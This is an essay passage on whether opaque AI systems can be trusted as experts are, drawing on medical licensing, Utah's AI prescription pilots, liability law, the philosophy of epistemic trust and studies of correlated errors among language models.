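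The Boeing 737 MAX's certificate looked the same as any other to airlines and passengers. It was less reliable evidence of safety because some of the people checking the aircraft worked for Boeing and the officials who signed the certificate had an outdated understanding of the aircraft. Both problems can easily arise with AI, since developers often know far more than regulators and can change their products much faster than Boeing could change an aircraft.

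### Passing the examination

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 beat the pass mark on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination by more than 20 points. But medical boards don't license people for passing the examination alone. The examination confirms what a candidate learned over years of training, and a model can do well on it without any of the other abilities that training develops.

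In a 2025 study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested how much models' scores on medical multiple-choice questions depended on familiar question formats. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A student who had worked out the answers should have scored nearly as well as before, but the accuracy of the six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points.

Knowing the answers is also different from helping a patient. In an experiment led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, about 1,300 members of the British public tried to decide what might be wrong in an invented medical case, some using a language model and others without one. The models identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full case descriptions. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than the group without them. They often misunderstood the advice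 or left out important details, which junior doctors learn on the wards to ask for.

Developers have since released much better models, and these gaps may have narrowed. Even if they have, a near-perfect score on one kind of test is still weak evidence about abilities that the test doesn't measure.

### Approving a product or licensing a practitioner

Regulators already approve medical AI systems as medical devices. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without testing in a trial whether patients do better.

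Device approval can still be rigorous. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and doesn't need a specialist to read the images. The company had tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, where it caught 87 percent of those who had more than mild disease and cleared about 90 percent of the others. The approval covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and photographs from a specified camera. A doctor's scope of practice is much wider, since a licensed dermatologist may legally treat many conditions outside her specialty.

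Approval of this kind suits a product with one job, but it works poorly for a general medical chatbot because nobody can list in advance the questions patients will ask. In 2025 the physician Eric Bressman and colleagues therefore asked in *JAMA Internal Medicine* whether it was time to license clinical AI as we license practitioners. A bill introduced in Congress that year, the Healthy Technology Act, would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved it.

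Some parts of licensing would be easier with a machine than with a doctor. Supervisors could give it thousands of past cases in an afternoon and repeat the ones it got wrong. Discipline would be harder. A board might hesitate to suspend a widely used model, because that would stop its work everywhere at once rather than in a single practice. A mistake in granting the licence would also affect every patient who used the model.

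### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has come closest to trying to credential an AI system as it would a professional. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A patient answers questions about side effects and changes in health, and the system recommends renewing the drug or refers the case. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

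Utah allows Doctronic's AI program to handle prescriptions under a legal waiver, not a licence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah set its own requirements aside, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) explicitly states that Utah is not endorsing the product. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time for any reason. A patient who knew only that Utah permits the service might easily assume that it had passed something like the exams doctors take to be licensed.

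The state's plan resembles supervised training. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may renew drugs in that class by itself. After that, doctors check a random sample of about 10 percent of renewals. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious-error rate of up to about 1.2 percent.

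The early results were mixed. Doctronic had claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported. In figures from the pilot's first months, given in Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the remaining cases it asked for more information or a closer check, and doctors thought this was justified 69 percent of the time. For every 1,000 requests, this means:

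- 720 recommendations to renew, about 65 of which the doctor disagreed with
- 280 cases held back, about 87 of which the doctor thought the system was being too cautious

The doctors and the system therefore agreed in about 85 percent of cases. The disagreements may not have been dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disputed cases "minor-to-moderate" or lower. But the office relied largely on Doctronic's own monthly reports and analyses, though it also had a security test by an outside firm. Doctors were still approving every renewal when Origo reported on the pilot in October.

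The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment and that patients who renew without one can stay on the wrong treatment for years. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) noted, for example, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but Doctronic's system can't.

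An AI system should be compared with what doctors actually do, and some doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring access to a patient's existing health records and weighed the benefits against the information prescribers normally have. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

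Utah's later agreements have stricter oversight. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne creams and gels, including first prescriptions. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 afterwards. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). This is better than letting the company report on itself. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to move on to each new phase, the system must match the reviewing doctors at least 95 percent of the time and miss no patient for whom the drug is unsuitable.

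Doctronic's 91 percent on renewals would not have met that threshold. Even a perfect score over 100 patients would be limited evidence, especially about unsuitable patients, since the group may include only a handful of them. It is sensible to accept this uncertainty for acne creams, because their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

Each Nolla prescription also carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Pharmacists can see that AI produced it, but the credential on it belongs to someone who, in the later phases, may never have looked at the patient's case.

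### Checking the checkers

States can also try to credential the people who test AI. Illinois passed an AI audit law in 2026, and a California bill introduced in 2025 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. This is more familiar than licensing a machine, because auditors are people whom a state can examine and strike off. But a register that anyone can join shows only who the auditors are. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, they have the same reason to be lenient as the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA.

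Ross mentions international standards bodies that are developing something like a credentialing process for AI. But ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can hold that certificate and still sell an inaccurate classifier.

### The system that changes after approval

A dermatologist keeps her licence while she keeps learning, because a course on a new treatment is unlikely to make her forget what a melanoma looks like. Retraining a neural network can make it lose abilities it had before. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from other numbers 84 percent of the time in March 2023 but only 51 percent in June, though the product's name had not changed. One cause was that the newer version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

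If a regulator barred all changes to a system, nobody could correct its errors or adapt it to new cameras and patients. Requiring a new approval for every change might lead developers to put off useful repairs. As a compromise, the FDA lets a company submit a plan that describes its intended changes, how it will test them, and what results it will accept. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works for changes such as retraining a mole classifier on photographs from a new camera. It helps much less with a chatbot whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will get worse.

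Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the state's written approval for changes to the company's protocol. A company could in principle follow the same protocol with a different model, unless the protocol specifies which one. A meaningful credential has to specify the version that passed the tests, and the certifier needs to know when the developer replaces it.

Ross recognises that time is a problem for her proposal. She says that people trust the institutions that certify experts because those institutions have a long history of success, whereas our history with opaque AI is "short and checkered". She suggests that we might measure an AI system's history in epochs instead of years, though she calls this idea highly speculative. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, so a network can go through many in a short time.

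This doesn't solve the problem. Epochs measure how much practice a network has had, and too many passes through the same examples can make it worse at new ones. The history Ross herself describes is the certifiers' record of approving generations of doctors and seeing how they turned out. Nobody has that record for AI yet, and training a model for longer can't supply it. Utah could start building one by publishing how the systems it has let through each phase perform afterwards, including any it has to withdraw.

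## Does trust in experts require someone who can be held responsible?

A patient can sue a dermatologist who misses her melanoma, or report him to his regulator. She can't sue a classifier that misses it, though she may be able to sue someone else. Some philosophers think this difference matters even before anything goes wrong. In their view, believing an expert whose reasoning we can't follow requires trust, and we can only trust someone who can answer for a mistake.

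### Kant's neighbours

The moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, Baier says, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. He had never agreed to keep time for them, and they relied on his habits without trusting him to do anything for them.

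Baier holds that trusting someone means giving them the power to harm something we care about and expecting goodwill in return. A person can therefore betray our trust, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A dermatologist who glances at a mole while reading his messages and tells the patient it's harmless has wronged her, even if he happens to be right. A classifier that gets the right answer from a blurred photograph is also right by luck, but it hasn't wronged her.

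The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the word "trust" less strictly, and thinks one kind of trust is no longer questioning something, as a climber trusts her rope. Koskinen accepts that people may feel this way about ropes and machines, but asks when a responsible scientist is justified in doing so.

### Honest physicists

Six years after his paper about the 99 physicists, Hardwig published *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), in which he asked what B has to believe about A before relying on A's word. A must be good at the subject, tell the truth, work carefully and have a realistic idea of how much he knows. If a gifted physicist invents his data, his colleagues have no good reason to believe his results, but they may have no way of finding out. A claim about charmed particles may therefore depend on the honesty of somebody in one of the five regional groups. Hardwig called the trustworthiness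 of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

One reply is that scientists behave well out of self-interest. Fraud can end a career, so perhaps B can count on A's self-interest without knowing anything about A's character. Hardwig thought better policing could reduce the need for trust but never remove it, because the people who look for fraud have to be honest too. Journal editors, for example, trust reviewers to read a paper carefully and not to steal its ideas.

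Trusting a colleague doesn't excuse a scientist from checking their work, though. Ratti (2018) argues in *Epistemic Trust* that senior authors who put their names on a dishonest colleague's work are responsible for the misconduct because they trusted him blindly.

Replacing a person with a classifier removes some of the risks that made character important, such as the risk that someone will invent data to win a grant or rush through the last photographs at the end of the week. But a hospital that buys a classifier still depends on the honesty of the company that tested it.

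### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen combines these ideas into an argument about AI in science. It has roughly five steps:

1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds for trusting people who can take responsibility for that work.
3. Depending on an instrument is acceptable for the same reason. Someone understands it, answers for it and deserves trust.
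4. Nobody understands an essentially opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for it.
5. So scientists who depend on such a system have no suitable person to trust.

She illustrates step 3 with a bridge. When we cross one, we trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of science that covers both its networks of trust and its use of opaque systems. She doesn't conclude that scientists should give up AI.

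Koskinen's main reason for thinking that taking responsibility requires understanding is that research involves value judgments. A scientist has to decide, for example, which kind of error is worse, and colleagues who can't check her work trust her to make such choices acceptably. In the mole case, a more cautious dermatologist catches more melanomas but also sends more people for unnecessary surgery, and he can explain why he accepts that trade-off. Koskinen thinks a network trained to sort moles may end up with similar trade-offs that nobody chose or can defend.

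This is only partly true of a mole classifier. Its developers normally choose the score above which it labels a mole suspicious, so they can say how many missed cancers they were willing to accept. But they may not know which patients' cancers it will miss. If the network tends to miss melanomas that are pink instead of dark, people with pink melanomas will do worse without anyone having decided that they should, and possibly without anyone realising it.

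Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system might together count as a single responsible agent. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that a tool can become part of someone's thinking, and that we don't ask people to monitor their own memories. Koskinen replies that science does ask something like this. Historians are suspicious of recollections because they know how memory fails. A scientist who uses a familiar instrument without thinking about it can stop and explain how it works, or find someone who can. A scientist using an opaque classifier will probably notice if it labels a seagull as a toaster, but she is poorly placed to notice a subtler mistake.

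She makes one important exception. If an AI system only suggests a hypothesis, and scientists then test it without using an opaque system, the first system's opacity does no harm.

### Can one answer for something one does not understand?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects step 4. He says that taking responsibility for a system could mean either of two things:

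- knowing everything relevant about how it works internally
- being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures

Peters thinks Koskinen relies on the stronger meaning, which would make responsibility impossible even where we take it for granted. Parents don't fully understand why their three-year-old does things, and his brain is more complex than any existing AI system, but we commonly hold them responsible for the damage he causes. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's argument gives companies an excuse, since a developer could say that nobody is to blame for a product nobody understands.

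Koskinen answered in 2024 that developers can be morally and legally responsible for tools they don't understand, but that they can't take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. For that, someone must be able to describe on request how a classification was reached and what the criteria were.

Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks this is still too demanding. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She points to the plaques that led her to the diagnosis and mentions her training and accuracy on earlier scans. That seems to be enough to justify trusting her, although something she didn't notice may have influenced her. Software that explains an opaque model can also highlight part of a scan, and the developers can report how they trained the model and how often it is right. They can test the explanation by hiding the highlighted part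 and seeing whether the model does worse. Peters admits none of these methods is foolproof. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research using opaque AI might deserve somewhat less of it than research done by people alone.

The example of the child proves less than Peters wants. A father who pays for a window his son broke has taken responsibility for the damage, but his willingness to pay gives us no reason to believe the boy's story about how it broke. Someone can likewise answer for a system's mistakes without giving us any reason to believe its outputs, so Koskinen is right to distinguish responsibility from reasons for belief.

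Koskinen's own standard, however, excludes many human experts. Chick sexers often can't state their criteria, and a dermatologist who recognises melanomas on sight may state the wrong ones. We still have good reason to trust them because of their training, their record and the checks on their mistakes. Koskinen could reply that in science a claim's justification doesn't depend on how anyone thought of it. Once a historian has shown that a letter's paper is too recent, for example, it doesn't matter that she first suspected a forgery on a hunch. That reply works for the letter, but when a dermatologist diagnoses a melanoma at a glance, there may be no separate argument for the diagnosis until the laboratory report arrives.

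Peters has the stronger argument on responsibility, but he isn't defending completely opaque systems. He says scientists need more than accuracy from developers, including explanations that are faithful enough to the model for the purpose at hand, and he accepts that current methods may be far from providing them. A hospital whose classifier outputs only "benign" doesn't meet his conditions either.

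### AlphaFold2

Ortmann goes further than Peters in replying to Koskinen, arguing that well-established reliability is enough. The argument relies on the example of AlphaFold2. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, but AlphaFold2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids.

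Biologists had an unusually good way to test AlphaFold2. Every two years since 1994, research groups have entered a competition called CASP. They predict protein structures that other scientists have worked out but not yet published, so they can't look up the answers. In the 2020 round, according to The Decoder, AlphaFold2 predicted about 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experiments could.

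AlphaFold2 is a good counterexample to step 3, because scientists had excellent reasons to rely on it even though no engineer could explain each prediction. But it doesn't refute Hardwig, because the competition would have been worthless if someone had leaked the structures, or if the laboratories had got them wrong and concealed it. Biologists still had to trust the people who tested the system, as Ortmann accepts.

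A competition score also doesn't settle how far to rely on the next prediction. AlphaFold2 attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure, which helps if the scores are right. A study described by RPI (2026) found that every protein-folding tool tested overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. The researcher, Makhatadze, recommends checking predictions with physics-based methods. A team that included Berkeley Lab compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and concluded that they are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", which experiments must still confirm in detail. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of some claims made for AlphaFold, cites a survey in which only 6 percent of structural biologists said they usually or always trust its results.

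If biologists treat AlphaFold2's predictions as hypotheses, it falls under Koskinen's exception and isn't a counterexample. But not everyone does. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that researchers largely take the predictions at face value for further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and do experiments only much later. Ortmann's argument is strongest here, because the researchers depend on an opaque system for a while. But errors are also less dangerous here than in skin cancer diagnosis. A wrong structure will probably waste some chemists' time before it harms a patient, whereas a patient whose cancerous mole is wrongly cleared goes home untreated.

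### How often do negligent doctors answer for it?

Heidari and Mohseni add that AI systems have no reputation to lose and that nobody can sanction them the way a profession sanctions its members, although we can hold their developers to account. How much this difference matters depends partly on how often professionals are sanctioned.

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Doctors reviewed about 30,000 hospital records from New York State in 1984 and judged which patients had been injured by treatment and whether the treatment was negligent. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues reported that 8 of the 280 patients injured by negligence had filed malpractice claims. The rate was about 1.5 percent after adjusting for how the researchers had sampled the records. A later study in Utah and Colorado found that 97 percent of patients injured by negligence didn't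 sue.

People who did sue often got something. In 2006 David Studdert and colleagues published a review of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The insurers had paid in 73 percent of the claims where an error had injured the patient, and in 28 percent of those where reviewers found no error. If we multiply the New York figure by the first of these, we get

1.5% × 73% ≈ 1.1%,

so only about 1 negligent injury in 100 may have led to a payment. This is rough, because the two studies covered different patients and years.

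A 1996 follow-up of the New York claims found that the severity of a patient's disability predicted payment, but the reviewers' finding of negligence did not.

Comparable figures for discipline are scarce. In 2011 the campaign group Public Citizen found that state medical boards had taken no action against 55 percent of 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to practise there. Studdert and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than 90 percent of doctors with at least five paid malpractice claims were still practising.

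These figures need some caution because they are American, some are decades old, and reviewers often disagree about whether care was negligent. Many of the injuries also healed quickly, and few people sue over brief injuries. But even allowing for these limitations, a negligent doctor will usually face no formal consequences.

Rare punishment might still make doctors careful if they feared it, and New York doctors in the Harvard project estimated their risk of being sued at about three times the real figure. But in 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found little sign that a greater threat of malpractice suits improves care. So a patient would be wiser to rely on her dermatologist's being conscientious, as Hardwig suggested, than on her ability to sue him. Most conscientious doctors would presumably stay that way if nobody ever sued them. Losing the ability to punish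 whoever makes the judgment is therefore a smaller loss than it first appears. An injured patient has a greater need for someone who will investigate the error, tell her about it and pay for her care.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

When a doctor makes the final decision, he is the person most likely to be held responsible. Courts generally treat the AI system's output as one more piece of information and ask whether he used it competently. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent thought he had failed in his duty if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI system may therefore look worse than one who never had it, which gives doctors a reason to agree with it.

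The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in her view the nearest human operator can similarly protect a company by taking the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. This is a real danger for a doctor who has a few seconds to approve each of several hundred results.

If no clinician was involved, the organisation that used the system is usually held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars because he had relied on its chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, people who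 develop, modify or use an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. In England, a patient whom DERM had wrongly discharged would presumably claim against the NHS trust, which could then try to recover the money from the supplier.

Developers can also be liable. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot software killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury found the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, 67 percent responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The jurors didn't have to know what the software's neural networks had computed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. People at Tesla made and understood these decisions,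 which supports Peters's view that opacity doesn't free a developer from responsibility.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

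Proving a defect in an opaque system could be hopeless, so the directive lightens the claimant's burden. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely. She doesn't need to explain how the AI system works. The company can keep its opaque system, but it bears more of the risk that no one can prove what went wrong.

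Under the directive, a company can escape liability if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed that defence. A developer might try to use this defence for a network whose flaws nobody could see, but it should arguably fail if more testing would have exposed them. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair refusal of a loan or a job. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned its proposal for a separate directive to help people bring claims over harm from AI when someone was at fault.

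Some patients will have no claim against anyone. Suppose a classifier catches 97 percent of melanomas, its maker discloses that rate, and the hospital uses it exactly as the regulator approved. It will miss about three of every 100 melanomas. The patients affected could argue that the product was less safe than they were entitled to expect, but a court may well decide that it performed as promised and that nobody was careless. They would be in much the same position if a careful dermatologist had missed the cancer, since the law doesn't treat every wrong diagnosis as negligence.

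## Can anyone check an AI's work as experts check one another's?

A patient lacks the training to catch her dermatologist's mistakes, but she can reasonably hope that his colleagues will catch some of them, since they read his notes, take over his patients and discuss difficult cases with him. If he misses a melanoma, a second dermatologist might find it, which compensating the patient would not do. An expert whose errors nobody could catch would be much harder to trust, however honest he was.

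*Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (Wagenknecht 2014) distinguishes two ways of depending on a colleague. A scientist's dependence is *opaque* if she lacks the expertise to do her colleague's part of the work and assess it thoroughly, and *translucent* if she has that expertise. Many cases fall in between. A patient depends opaquely on her dermatologist, while a second dermatologist depends translucently on the first. The second may accept the first's diagnosis because he is busy, but the patient is safer because he could examine the mole and challenge the diagnosis.

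A mole classifier is an awkward case for this distinction because a dermatologist can do its task by looking at the mole himself, but can't assess how the classifier did it. He may notice a wrong label, but not that a correct one depended on the clinic's lighting and that the classifier will make mistakes elsewhere. If the classifier is more accurate than he is, he may be the one who is wrong when they disagree.

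### How well do experts catch each other's mistakes?

Experts miss many errors when they check each other's work. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published a test of 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training them made little difference. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* quotes an editor who described a similar test with eight errors, in which a few reviewers found four or five and quite a lot found none.

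A journal usually asks more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers independently has a 29 percent chance of spotting an error, at least one will spot it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.71³). In practice the figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the others too.

A second doctor's diagnosis often differs from the first. In 2017 Monica Van Such and colleagues looked at 286 patients whose primary care clinicians had referred them to the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The final diagnosis was the same as the original for 12 percent, more precise for 66 percent and distinctly different for 21 percent. These were probably harder cases than usual, since a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis has less reason to refer the patient. The study doesn't show that the second diagnosis was always right.

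Joann Elmore and colleagues compared 115 pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with the diagnoses agreed on by a panel of experienced specialists. In 2016 the team reported that single pathologists disagreed with the panel 24.7 percent of the time, and that second opinions on every biopsy would have cut this to 18.1 percent.

Elmore's results for skin are more worrying. In a 2017 study, pathologists looking at slides of early invasive melanoma matched the panel's diagnosis only 43 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for plainly harmless moles. So even laboratory diagnoses, which serve as the right answers when testing a mole classifier, are uncertain in some of the cases that matter most.

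Human checking still helps, despite these poor figures. Second opinions would have removed about a quarter of the errors on breast biopsies, and a reviewer who spots a mistake can usually say what it is, so the author can fix it.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

Suppose three dermatologists each misjudge 10 percent of moles. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same mole in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 1 mole in 1,000. If the second and third just repeat the first, all three will be wrong about 100 moles in 1,000, but the patient will still hear three doctors agree.

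Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree with him tells a novice nothing new. To see why, let H be the claim that a mole is cancerous, and let X and Y be two experts who both assert it. The strength of their combined evidence is the product of two fractions:

- P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)
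- P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Even someone who agrees with X only 40 percent of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

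Now suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. A doctor flags 90 percent of the melanomas and, wrongly, 10 percent of the harmless moles, so he flags 90 of each. A mole that he flags therefore has a 50 percent chance of being a melanoma. What a second doctor with the same record adds depends on how many errors they share:

| Second doctor | Melanomas both flag | Harmless moles both flag | Chance that a mole both flag is a melanoma |
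|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Shares 60% of the first doctor's errors | 86 | 54 | 61% |
| Copies the first doctor | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Goldman describes two ways a second expert can become partly independent of the first. The second expert can reach a conclusion separately, for example by doing a different experiment. Or they can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first expert never considered, and agree only after answering them. A second classifier that outputs only a label has to reach its conclusion separately, because the first classifier gives it no reasons to examine.

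Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He thinks the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and the examples are unconvincing. One way to challenge the guru example is to ask how the followers chose him. If they are good judges of gurus, the size of his following is some evidence that he is reliable, even though none of them has checked what he said today.

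If 50 hospitals test a classifier and decide to keep it, a 51st can learn something about the classifier from their decisions. But a patient learns nothing more about her own mole if all 50 run the same software on the same photograph.

### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with language models, because hundreds of them can take the same tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, pairs matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a test with more options, pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

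Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract human students too. Test makers also make mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models apparently got wrong. On one, every model chose the same answer that the test marked wrong, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. But a few bad questions can't explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies.

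Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses when the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time, both would be wrong in 0.64 percent of cases (0.08 × 0.08) if their errors were independent, but in about 4.8 percent with a correlation of 0.56.

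Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. The figure measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. Voting still helped a little in some cases, but on a set of safety questions the majority was right only 68 percent of the time, while the three models averaged 71 percent. In a wider group of six models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company, and the experiment doesn't show why.

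Even when the errors of each pair of models have a low correlation, all the models can be wrong together more often than independence would predict. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and each pair is wrong together 1 percent of the time, as independence predicts. All three could still be wrong together in anywhere from 0 to 1 percent of cases, while full independence would make it 0.1 percent. Chen (2026) proves a general version of this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and argues that the important number is how often every model is wrong at once, because a vote can't select an answer that none of the models gave.

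Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same mathematics problems. They all failed 17 of 330, or 5.2 percent, which was more than twice what he predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

Voting can also fail when one of the models has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model scored 90.5 percent. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), related models outvoted a better one that had the correct answer to questions about images. Five of the 17 models there belonged to the same family, so they were more like Goldman's followers than independent witnesses.

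Shared errors also weaken the protection people get from asking someone else. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed its top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the companies had chosen applicants independently, about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

### Can several opaque models vouch for one another?

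These results bear directly on Ross's proposal for showing that an opaque system is trustworthy. She suggests building several opaque models with different architectures, training them on different data, and seeing whether they reach the same decision. She thinks there may be no better way, though in 2022 she wasn't sure that enough different models existed.

Many models now exist, but Ross's proposal also needs them to differ from one another. These studies don't properly test the proposal, because they use language models trained on much of the same internet text. Two mole classifiers trained on different patients in different countries, with different cameras, might share far fewer errors. Still, the studies show that a hospital can't assume two products make independent errors just because they come from different companies.

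It could measure how often both classifiers are wrong about the same mole, but only by testing them on many moles with known diagnoses. If each classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.25 percent of moles, or one in 400. By the rule of three, finding no shared errors in 300 moles would not rule out a rate of 1 percent, which is four times as high.

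Disagreement between two classifiers can reveal errors even when their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If they give the same mole different labels, at least one is wrong, and the hospital can send the patient to a dermatologist. Suppose each is wrong 10 percent of the time and they share 60 percent of their errors. Among 100 moles, they would both be wrong about 6 and disagree about 8. Reviewing those 8 would catch 4 of the first classifier's 10 errors.

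A second reader may be more useful if it works differently from the first. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker, openly available models shared few errors with the leading ones, so adding five of them to a group of six doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The three leading models voting alone were still slightly more accurate than the mixed group, so the finding doesn't justify consulting bad judges. But it does support combining a classifier with a dermatologist, who learned from patients and textbooks and probably makes different mistakes.

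But the dermatologist has to form his own opinion first. If he just glances at the label "benign" and approves it, he is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and his approval is no further evidence that the label is correct.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

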